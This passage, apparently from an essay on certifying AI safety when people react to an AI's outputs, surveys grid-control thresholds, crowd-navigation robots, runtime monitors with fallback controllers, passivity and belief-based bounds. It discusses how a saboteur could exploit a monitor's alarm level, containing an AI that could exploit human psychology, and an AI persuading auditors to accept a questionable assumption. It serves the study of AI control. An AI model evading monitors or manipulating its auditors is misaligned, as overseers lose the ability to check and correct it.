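A real grid's state has many components, such as the imbalance in each district. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extends the result to states with d components by treating the control problem as a game. In each round the controller picks a correction, and an opponent sees it and picks the response. The opponent's responses must all be consistent with slope L, apart from a fixed extra amount, and she wins if the state goes to infinity. Liu proves that one player always has a winning strategy, and that it is the controller exactly when L is below a threshold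 Γ.

| Components of the state | Threshold Γ |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.91 |
| 2 | between 1.4 and 2.91 |
| 100 | below 1.141 |
| 1,000 | below 1.020 |

One feedback law works for every L below the threshold, so engineers don't have to know L exactly. At or above the threshold, every law fails for some f, even without noise.

As the number of components grows, Γ approaches 1. Roughly speaking, the opponent can choose from so many directions that she can keep sending the state far from any state the controller has observed. With 1,000 components, the steepest slope that the best possible feedback can tolerate is less than 2% higher than the steepest an inactive AI can tolerate.

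The result is less discouraging if the components resemble one another. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) studies a network in which the same unknown f, with one number as its input, describes every member. If the controller can see the whole network, the threshold is 2.91 divided by the largest total weight of influence on any one member. If two others influence each trader with a weight of 1, the threshold is about 1.46, whether the network has 10 traders or 1,000. What the AI learns about one trader applies to all. The comparison with Liu suggests that differences between people hinder control more than the number of people does.

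### What the threshold assumes about people

These theorems assume that f never changes, so each observation remains useful. Traders who learn violate this assumption. If they could switch between f(y) = Ly and f(y) = −Ly from hour to hour, any correction that helped in one case would worsen the imbalance in the other, so the imbalance could grow without limit whenever L was above 1.

People also remember. Guo reports a partial result for an f that depends on the last p states, where L limits how much a change of one unit in any of them can change the next state. No feedback law works for every such f if

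L + 1/2 ≥ (1 + 1/p)(pL)^(1/(p+1))

This rules out every L above about 1.80 with a memory of two states, and every L above about 0.95 with a memory of seven. In a panic, reactions might grow more than proportionally with the state, and then no finite L describes them.

The controller must also be able to observe the state and add corrections of any size directly to it. Set-points come close to meeting this requirement while the batteries last, but a forecast doesn't, because nobody knows how many megawatts a sentence in it will add. Also, f depends only on the state, but the gas plant's owner watches the AI's corrections and responds to them.

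The positive half of the theorem therefore doesn't transfer to people. The negative half partly does, because enlarging the uncertainty set can't make the controller's task easier. If the engineers' set for traders includes every fixed f with an L of 3, no AI that acts through such corrections can pass, whatever else the set contains. This confirms premise 4 for steep reactions but gives no reason to believe it for shallow ones.

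### The freezing robot

Robot navigation through crowds gives a physical example of a model that leaves no acceptable action. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe once the crowd is complicated enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

These planners used probabilities rather than worst cases, but their predictions widened similarly. The further ahead a planner predicted, the more places each pedestrian might be, until the possible positions covered the room. Better predictions seem like the obvious fix.

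*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a large enough crowd would leave a robot no free path even if the robot knew exactly where everyone was going to walk. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder block a corridor however well the robot predicts their paths. They would probably move aside for the robot, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this. A smaller uncertainty set doesn't help if it excludes the reaction that makes a safe path possible.

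Trautman solved this by predicting the paths of the robot and the people together. He started with a separate prediction for each and lowered the probability of any combination in which two paths came very close. He rejected the simpler assumption that people always give way, because it would make the robot dangerously aggressive. If someone doesn't move aside as the robot approaches, his planner gives more weight to its observations and steers around them.

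Trautman tested the planners at lunchtime in a Caltech dining hall, where the robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. The study included 488 runs across all methods, including human drivers. Trautman walked near the robot, and a run counted as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because it was about to hit a person or a wall.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed predictions, no cooperation | 126 | 63.5% |
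| Simpler predictions, with cooperation | 89 | 28.1% |
| Detailed predictions, with cooperation | 108 | 19.4% |

Trautman's presence may have affected how people behaved, and he used his own judgement in deciding to stop the robot. Still, the differences are large, and the planner with simpler predictions did much better than the one that ignored cooperation.

The planner without cooperation often crept along the walls to avoid people, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely. Excessive caution about people therefore made the robot more dangerous. Another planner stopped when a collision seemed likely. It couldn't make progress through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre and had to wait for them to thin out.

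Modelling cooperation does not guarantee that a planner will succeed, though. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all the autonomous planners that Trautman tested at that density failed consistently. In one run, a diner amused himself by staying in front of the robot wherever it turned. If the worst-case set includes behaviour like his, no plan is guaranteed to get the robot through. The robot could at least stand still safely, because it never moved faster than 0.3 metres per second, but the grid AI has no equally safe way of doing nothing.

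### Comparing the forecast with silence

If the model allows readers to do anything, they may do it even on a morning when the AI issues no forecast. An AI that stays silent therefore fails the specification, even though it has caused nothing.

A natural response is to hold the AI responsible only for the difference it makes. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, runs a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis, gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

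Let R(m) be the traders' reaction to a forecast m, and R(0) their reaction to silence. The engineers might require that the forecast change the reaction by at most 50 megawatts:

|R(m) − R(0)| ≤ 50

Suppose their model assumes only that each reaction lies between −10,000 and 10,000 megawatts. The two reactions could then differ by up to 20,000 megawatts, so the forecast fails by even more than before. Even a blank page fails, unless the model also assumes that traders react to a blank page as they do to silence.

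The engineers could compare the worst outcome when the AI issues the forecast with the worst outcome when it doesn't. Both are 10,000 megawatts, so the difference is zero and every forecast passes this test, including one that the AI wrote to cause a panic. Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. If the model says only that the chance of a blackout is between 0% and 10% with or without the forecast, the forecast might add 10 percentage points or nothing.

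To get a useful answer, the engineers have to link the two cases. For example, they could assume that a forecast never moves any of 1,000 traders by more than 0.05 megawatts from what she would have done in silence. The difference is then at most 50 megawatts. This is the kind of sensitivity assumption used in performative prediction, with silence as one of the two policies, so it is the sort of bound that premise 3 rules out.

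The comparison is still worth making because its assumption is weaker than an absolute bound. Cold weather and rumours might move traders by thousands of megawatts, but these effects cancel out if they are the same with and without the forecast. However, nobody can observe the same morning both ways. The engineers could withhold the forecast on random mornings, but that would measure its average effect, not its largest.

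It also isn't clear what counts as doing nothing. Traders who have read a forecast every day for years may take a missing one as a sign of trouble, so withholding it can influence them too. The engineers could instead compare the grid with one that never had a forecast, but after a few years nobody would know how traders on such a grid would behave.

### What data can refute

Data can sometimes show that a set is too small. In a test called model invalidation, control engineers check whether any combination of reaction and disturbance in the set could have produced the recorded behavior. If no combination could, the set is wrong.

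Suppose the engineers rely on the earlier bound for a trip around the loop through the traders, with a gain of 0.2 and an offset of 100 megawatts. If the bound holds, the total error stays below 400 megawatts as long as the AI's own error is at most 200. One day the total error is 100 megawatts, and the engineers work out that the traders contributed 130, while the AI's own error was 30 in the other direction. Under the bound, the traders could have contributed at most 0.2 × 100 + 100 = 120 megawatts, so this one day is enough to show that the bound is wrong.

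The engineers can repair the set by raising the offset to 110 megawatts or by raising the gain to 0.3. Both changes fit the observation, and the data don't favour either one. With the higher offset, the largest total error is (200 + 110)/0.8, or about 388 megawatts, and the certificate still holds. With the higher gain, the largest total error is 300/0.7, or about 429 megawatts, and the certificate fails.

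If every disturbance observed over the following years falls within the repaired set, this doesn't confirm that the set is large enough, because the same observations also fit every larger set, including those for which the grid is unsafe. A saboteur may also be waiting until the engineers have finished testing.

After 1,000 days without a violation, the engineers can be 95% confident that the daily chance of one is below about 0.3%, if the days are independent and alike. But a daily chance of 0.3% would mean about a two-in-three chance of at least one violation within a year. The days also stop being alike once the AI changes its policy or the traders learn something new.

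### Monitors and fallbacks

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI reply that engineers can detect a bad model while the system is running. A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and if the two disagree, a more conservative controller takes over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs. The simulation has no certified limit on its error, but a monitor could detect if the real ball behaved differently. Ammann's thesis describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

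On the grid, the backup has to act before the frequency leaves its permitted range, whereas a table-tennis robot that notices too late loses a point. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when reactions exceed 100 megawatts, which is half the slack, and the backup needs four minutes to stop them from growing. To stay within the slack, reactions must then grow by no more than 25 megawatts per minute.

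The engineers have replaced a limit on the size of a reaction with a limit on its speed. This can be an improvement, because speed is sometimes easier to control. For instance, the exchange's software could restrict how much traders change their positions each minute. Without such a rule, a reaction as fast as the market's to the false report in 2013 would be too fast for the backup.

A more careful design, called a black-box simplex architecture, switches to the backup before anything has gone wrong. The AI only has to keep the grid in a state from which the backup can recover, rather than keep it safe indefinitely. If the model predicts that two more steps under the AI would put the grid in a state from which the backup couldn't recover, the backup takes over at the next step.

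The engineers then have to prove much less about the AI, and only over a short period. They still need a limit on how far people can push the grid in those two steps, and a model of how people will react to the backup. Without that model, they can't tell which states are recoverable.

For some effects, any alarm comes too late. If a saboteur learns from the forecast which day the grid is weakest, she still knows it after the system switches to the backup. Similarly, if the winter forecasts persuade the operators to hold less capacity, a monitor that measures only the imbalance detects nothing at first, and the backup later has to work with the same depleted reserves.

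A monitor that tracked the reserves directly would catch this, if someone had thought to measure them. The engineers could also issue each certificate for a limited time, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, and shut the AI down or switch to a safe mode if they couldn't renew it. That would help against slow changes if they remeasured the grid's gain before each renewal.

People may also learn to exploit the monitor. A saboteur who knows the alarm level could push reactions past it on the coldest evening of the year, and so could a trader who profits when the backup is in charge. Lowering the alarm level to 50 megawatts would let the backup cope with reactions that grow by 37.5 megawatts per minute, but it would also make the alarm easier to set off. If ordinary reactions exceed 50 megawatts on one day in ten, the backup would take over on about 36 days a year. At a low enough alarm level,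 the AI would hardly ever run, and the certificate would again be one that only an inactive system could meet.

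## Alternatives to a bound in a fixed norm

A monitor and a backup still need a limit on how far or how fast people can push the grid. But engineers may know other things about a reaction besides its size, gain or speed. They may know that it works against the error that caused it, that people's beliefs can't stray far from the evidence, or that a person can take only certain actions in a given situation. Worst-case proofs can use all of this. If engineers knew such things about people who read a forecast, the argument would work against norm bounds but not against robust methods in general.

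### Passivity

The traders who gradually offset 2 megawatts for each megawatt of error failed the small-gain test, yet the error settled at about 67 megawatts. They were harmless because they pushed against the error. Passivity is the standard way to use knowledge about the direction of a response in a proof.

*Population Games, Stable Games, and Passivity* (Fox and Shamma, 2013) explains passivity with an electrical circuit in a box with two terminals. The power flowing into the box is the voltage times the current. A box with no power source is passive, which means that its stored energy can't rise by more than the energy that has flowed in, so it never returns more than it received plus what it held at the start. Two passive boxes can pass energy back and forth, but their total energy can't grow.

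Other systems have a counterpart to power, the product of input and output. On the grid, let w be the AI's own error, r the amount that traders offset, and y = w − r the error that remains. The traders are passive if r × y, added up to any point in time, is never negative. In that case

Σwy = Σy² + Σry ≥ Σy²

In the energy norm, the left side is at most ‖w‖‖y‖, so

‖y‖ ≤ ‖w‖

Under this condition, the remaining error never has more energy than the AI's own error, however strongly the traders react. The condition excludes the traders who acted a day late and made the error swing more and more widely. On the second day they offset 400 megawatts when the remaining error was −200 megawatts, so the product of the two was negative.

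But the grid's specification limits the peak error, and a passive reaction can store "energy" and release it all at once. Suppose the AI's own error is 200 megawatts in every hour of a day, and traders offset half of it for 23 hours. They have absorbed 23 × 100 × 100 = 230,000 units of energy, and they can return it all in the last hour and still be passive. They could add 390 megawatts to the error, bringing it to 590 and violating the specification.

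The engineers could rule this out by assuming that traders push against the error at every moment, not just on balance. The remaining error could then never exceed 200 megawatts, and the certificate would hold without any limit on the traders' gain. But this assumption is hard to justify, because a few traders who bet on a trend could violate it.

Engineers who build robots already assume that people are passive. When someone holds a machine's handle, the machine and the person's arm can set each other shaking, so the machine's designers need to know how the arm pushes back. *Controlling impedance at the man/machine interface* (Hogan, 1989) reviews experiments on this and concludes that the arm responds like a passive object, even though nerves and muscles actively control it. According to Dyck (2013), conventional analyses of teleoperation, in which a person steers a distant robot, assume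 that the operator adds no net energy.

When a person pushes a lever on purpose, engineers usually treat the push as a disturbance and assume passivity only for the arm's automatic response, so they don't have to predict what the person wants to do with the machine.

### Crowds that correct themselves

Fox and Shamma apply passivity to large populations whose members keep switching to strategies with higher payoffs. Suppose the grid's traders buy reserves either in the morning or at noon, and the price at each time rises by $1 for every 1% of traders who buy then. If 10% of the traders move from noon to the morning, the morning price rises by $10 and the noon price falls by $10, which makes the morning less attractive.

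Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable games and their dynamics*, call such situations stable games. If x and x′ are two ways in which the population could divide itself among the strategies, and F gives each strategy's payoff, a game is stable when

(x′ − x) · (F(x′) − F(x)) ≤ 0

for every such pair. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × (−10) + (−0.1) × 10 = −2.

Fox and Shamma define passivity in terms of rates of change. A learning rule is passive if, over the long run, people move towards strategies whose payoffs are rising. Several common rules are passive, including one in which people compare their own payoff with another strategy's and switch at a rate that depends on the difference. If everyone follows such a rule in a stable game, a quantity like stored energy cannot increase, and under slightly stricter conditions people gradually stop switching.

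The proof covers any rule in the class, so the engineers needn't know which one traders use. It also allows traders in certain stable games to react to an average of past prices or extrapolate from the latest trend. They may also avoid strategies that have recently become popular, whatever period they use to judge popularity. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications* (Hankins, Certório et al., 2025) proves convergence for a class that includes approximations of delays and some forms of bounded rationality.

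The theory doesn't cover some plausible learning rules. In the replicator dynamic, a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *Passivity Analysis of Replicator Dynamics and its Variations* (2018) shows that several first-order versions are passive but second-order versions aren't. *Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games* (2016) shows that for any learning rule that isn't passive, there is a generalised stable game in which it becomes unstable.

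The larger restriction is that passivity requires a stable game. Bank runs aren't stable, because each withdrawal makes waiting less attractive, and hoarding on the grid works the same way. Passivity therefore doesn't protect against the reactions that spread most dangerously. It is most useful where scarcity makes a choice less attractive as more people make it.

### What could play the part of energy?

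Limits on gain and passivity are both examples of integral quadratic constraints, a general form that Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer set out in 1997. Each constraint requires a quadratic expression in the input y and the reaction r to have a non-negative total over time. Three simple ones are

gain of at most g: Σ(g²y² − r²) ≥ 0

passivity: Σry ≥ 0

reaction between a and b times the input: Σ(r − ay)(by − r) ≥ 0

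The expression can also weight fast and slow signals differently. If engineers know several constraints, they can add them with any non-negative weights. Roughly, the loop is stable if its known part satisfies the opposite inequality with some margin at every frequency. This lets engineers use all the constraints they know in one proof. However, they still need evidence for each constraint, and both y and r must be numbers.

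The engineers could apply passivity to a conversation only if messages supplied something that reactions used up. Money doesn't work, because traders spend their own and the forecast gives them none. A trader is more like an amplifier, in which a weak signal controls power from a separate supply. An amplifier is passive only if the engineers count that supply as an input. For a trader, they would have to count her credit, which brings back the trading limits.

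Uncertainty is a better candidate for a bound, at least for a Bayesian reader. Suppose she gives a shortage probability p and we measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p). Her expected belief after reading a message equals her belief before it, so the expected square of each change in her belief equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. The expected squares can't add up to more than her initial uncertainty, however many messages she reads about the shortage.

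A trader who starts at 20% has 0.16 units of uncertainty. A forecast that moves her to 80% one day in four and to zero on the other days uses 0.12 units and leaves 0.04 on average. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have used this relationship to test whether people's beliefs move too much to be rational.

The limit does not hold for readers who make mistakes, such as the trader who treated ten coordinated bulletins as independent. It also applies to beliefs rather than megawatts, so a trader close to her buying threshold could use up very little of her uncertainty and still buy everything she can afford. Her uncertainty never runs out permanently, because there is a new question each morning about that day's supply.

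### A ball of beliefs

Economists have a worst-case method that limits beliefs directly. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, measure the distance between two probability models by relative entropy. If P is the original model and Q an alternative, the relative entropy of Q is

Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as data from Q become easier to distinguish from P. Hansen and Sargent's policymaker has a model but doubts it, so she chooses the policy that does best against the worst alternative within a fixed relative entropy of it. They call this set a ball, although relative entropy isn't a true distance, because exchanging P and Q can change its value.

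The method is closely related to H-infinity control. If random shocks are normally distributed, shifting their mean by μ standard deviations gives a relative entropy of μ²/2, so a limit on relative entropy works much like a limit on a disturbance's energy.

To choose the size of the ball, Hansen and Sargent ask how often a statistician with the available data would mistake one model for the other. This is the detection-error probability, and economists often set it at 10% or 20%. For T independent observations and a shift of μ standard deviations, it is

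Φ(−μ√T / 2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The formula limits how wrong the grid's traders can be without the data showing it. Suppose demand on winter mornings has a standard deviation of 400 megawatts. At a detection-error probability of 10%, the traders could be wrong about average demand by up to the following amounts.

| Mornings on record | Largest mistake in megawatts |
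| --- | --- |
| 20 | 229 |
| 100 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 32 |

If traders buy one extra megawatt for each megawatt by which they overestimate the average, the grid's 200 megawatts of slack will cover their mistakes once 27 mornings are on record. This is a numerical bound on a reaction that passes through beliefs, but it holds only if traders check their beliefs against the data, and the formula can't show that they do.

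*Robustly Optimal Monetary Policy with Near-Rational Expectations* (Woodford, 2010) uses relative entropy to limit how far the public's beliefs can differ from a central bank's model. The bank trusts its model but isn't sure that the public's expectations agree with it, and firms set today's prices partly by the inflation they expect. The bank therefore chooses a policy that performs as well as possible for any public beliefs within the limit.

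Woodford centres the ball on the predictions that are correct under whichever policy the bank chooses, so the ball moves when the policy changes. This partly answers the Lucas critique, because the engineers would have to assume only that traders are about as accurate under the new policy as under the old one, not that they keep the same beliefs.

In Woodford's model, the bank keeps the same long-run inflation target it would choose if expectations were fully rational. It still benefits from committing to policy in advance, and its best policy depends even more on past events. The bank can therefore guard against distorted beliefs and still act, and the guarantee it gets is meaningful. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that no useful norm-like bound can exist for an informational channel.

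The bound is weaker for rare events. The ball for 100 mornings allows a relative entropy of up to about 0.033 per morning, so traders could believe that a one-in-a-thousand disaster has a 1.7% chance, 17 times the correct figure. If traders panic at 1%, the bound doesn't rule out a panic.

A relative-entropy ball of any finite size excludes some mistaken beliefs, because relative entropy is infinite when traders think an event is possible and the original model gives it zero probability. For example, if the AI's model doesn't include a run that starts when the forecast opens with the word "brisk", enlarging the ball won't add it. The method also holds people's aims fixed, so it doesn't cover operators who have come to see spare capacity as wasteful.

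In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Christopher Sims objected that minimax policy, which aims for the best worst case, can violate basic principles of consistent choice. A minimax policy is often also the best policy for someone who holds a particular set of probabilities, and he argued that policymakers should check whether those probabilities are believable. He also worried that researchers would guard against small errors that are easy to handle mathematically and neglect larger ones.

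The objection about consistency matters less for a certificate, which only has to show that nothing in a set causes a failure, but the worry about neglected errors applies fully. The engineers could use a ball around the AI's demand model to get a precise answer about mistaken averages and still miss the change in the operators' attitudes that caused the blackout.

### People inside a safety game

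Engineers can model what a person might do next instead of limiting how far her beliefs stray. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes treating a conversation as a game between the AI and a "virtual adversary", who chooses the worst behaviour that the engineers consider possible for the person. For example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. If the chatbot tells him to microwave the kernels in a bowl, he might use a metal one, so it should tell him to use a microwave-safe bowl before anything dangerous happens.

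The proposal gives every situation z a safety value:

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over human behaviour, of the smallest future margin

The margin measures how far the system is from failure, and it is negative once a failure has occurred. If V is zero or more, the AI can prevent failure whatever the person does within the permitted set. That set can depend on the whole conversation. It can contain every possible action, while a narrower set might leave out harmful actions whose consequences the person understands.

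A safety filter uses this value while the AI is running. If an action would leave a fallback policy unable to keep everyone safe, the filter replaces that action, as the black-box simplex architecture does. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a system that starts safe stays safe whatever the human does within the permitted set, even if the AI's ordinary policy is unsafe. The proof assumes that the monitor is accurate, and its guarantee holds within the AI's own model of the interaction.

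In the microwave example, the permitted set of reactions from the child determines whether the chatbot can answer safely. Telling him to use a microwave-safe bowl helps only if the engineers assume that he will listen and can tell which bowls are safe. If the set still includes using the metal bowl, both instructions fail and the chatbot has to refuse. If the engineers remove that reaction, they have assumed a limit on how the child responds to what the chatbot says.

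The engineers can specify that limit without a norm, as a list of actions. A list suits words better than a number does, but the engineers still need evidence that it is complete. For aircraft, these lists rest on physical limits like maximum thrust. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate possible human responses, and they expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

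In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built guardrails of this kind for language models. They trained a small model in simulations to predict whether an AI's next action would eventually lead to failure and, if so, to suggest a safer one. In a driving simulation, this model on its own reached the goal safely in 77% of runs. The rate was 40% for GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, and 85% for a controller with access to the simulation's exact state.

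The guardrail's monitor correctly classified 99% of the actions from which the guardrail could still recover, but only 56% of those from which it couldn't, so it overestimated how often the guardrail could rescue the car. In a shopping test with a $50 budget, the guardrail stayed within budget from seven of eight starting carts, and GPT-4o did equally well without special training.

Another test is closer to the grid's forecast because the AI could only give advice to the driver, which was played by a second language model. With the guardrail's advice, the failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. When Pandya and colleagues told the simulated driver to listen only to advice that seemed urgent, the failure rate fell much less with advice, from 68% to 57%.

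The guardrail adapted to this driver by using persuasion as a means of control. It stressed the danger and wrote the recommended action in capitals. But it didn't have to work out what to recommend, because the researchers put the correct action in its prompt. The training also contained no worst-case human, so the results describe average performance against two simulated personalities, and a real driver might react differently from both.

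*Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, the thesis that includes this line of work, studies influence within single interactions and leaves repeated interactions for future work. It therefore does not cover cases like daily forecasts over a winter.

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that any world model used as a guardrail must include the human social world, because an AI's actions can cause as much unforeseen harm there as in the physical world. An AI that talks to people would also need an explicit model of its "common ground" with them, their shared understanding of the world. Worden wants engineers to build these models with symbolic methods or ordinary software, since he thinks nobody can make a workable theory of a large neural network.

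His argument supports premise 1, because a certificate that omits people misses much of what can go wrong. But it doesn't show that anyone can build the part that covers people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could, so they proposed sets of possible behaviours. However, a set wide enough to be credible can leave the AI with no acceptable action, as the frozen robot showed.

### Narrowing the domain

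Engineers can also avoid the problem by certifying only systems whose safety depends little on how people react. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely accepts this restriction in its concession about chatbots and individual behaviour. Natural language is too open-ended for anyone to formally specify safety for chatbots.

The restriction is partly deliberate. The approach is meant for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. Such a system would work inside a container, and only verified results would leave it. Each application would be narrow, but the same workflow could produce many of them.

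ARIA has since moved its programme further in this direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026 covers cyber and cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes, and puts cybersecurity first.

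An attacker, however clever or hostile, can reach a firewall only by sending it data. If engineers prove that the software handles every possible sequence of data correctly, they don't need a norm or a theory of her motives. The proof doesn't cover attacks that bypass the firewall, such as persuading an employee to let her in.

The thesis also covers outputs that people read. Its possible applications include energy forecasting, epidemiology and planning tools whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees. In these cases, people read the certificate too, and it can affect what they do. Suppose the grid AI proves that 300 megawatts of reserves are enough for the day, provided the operators keep another 100 megawatts of their own. The operators read that the plan is certified and release their 100 megawatts. The proof is still valid relative to its model, but one of its assumptions is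 now false because the operators acted on the result. The engineers could prevent this by locking the operators' reserves into the plan.

People also have to read the world model and the specification before anyone relies on them. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these documents as AI systems take over the search for proofs, and she wants AI to help write them. An AI that can't persuade the grid's operators might therefore still persuade its auditors that a questionable assumption about traders is safe. For this reason, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends narrow AI assistants and models that humans can audit. This reduces the risk, but the proof still doesn't cover the auditors' judgement.
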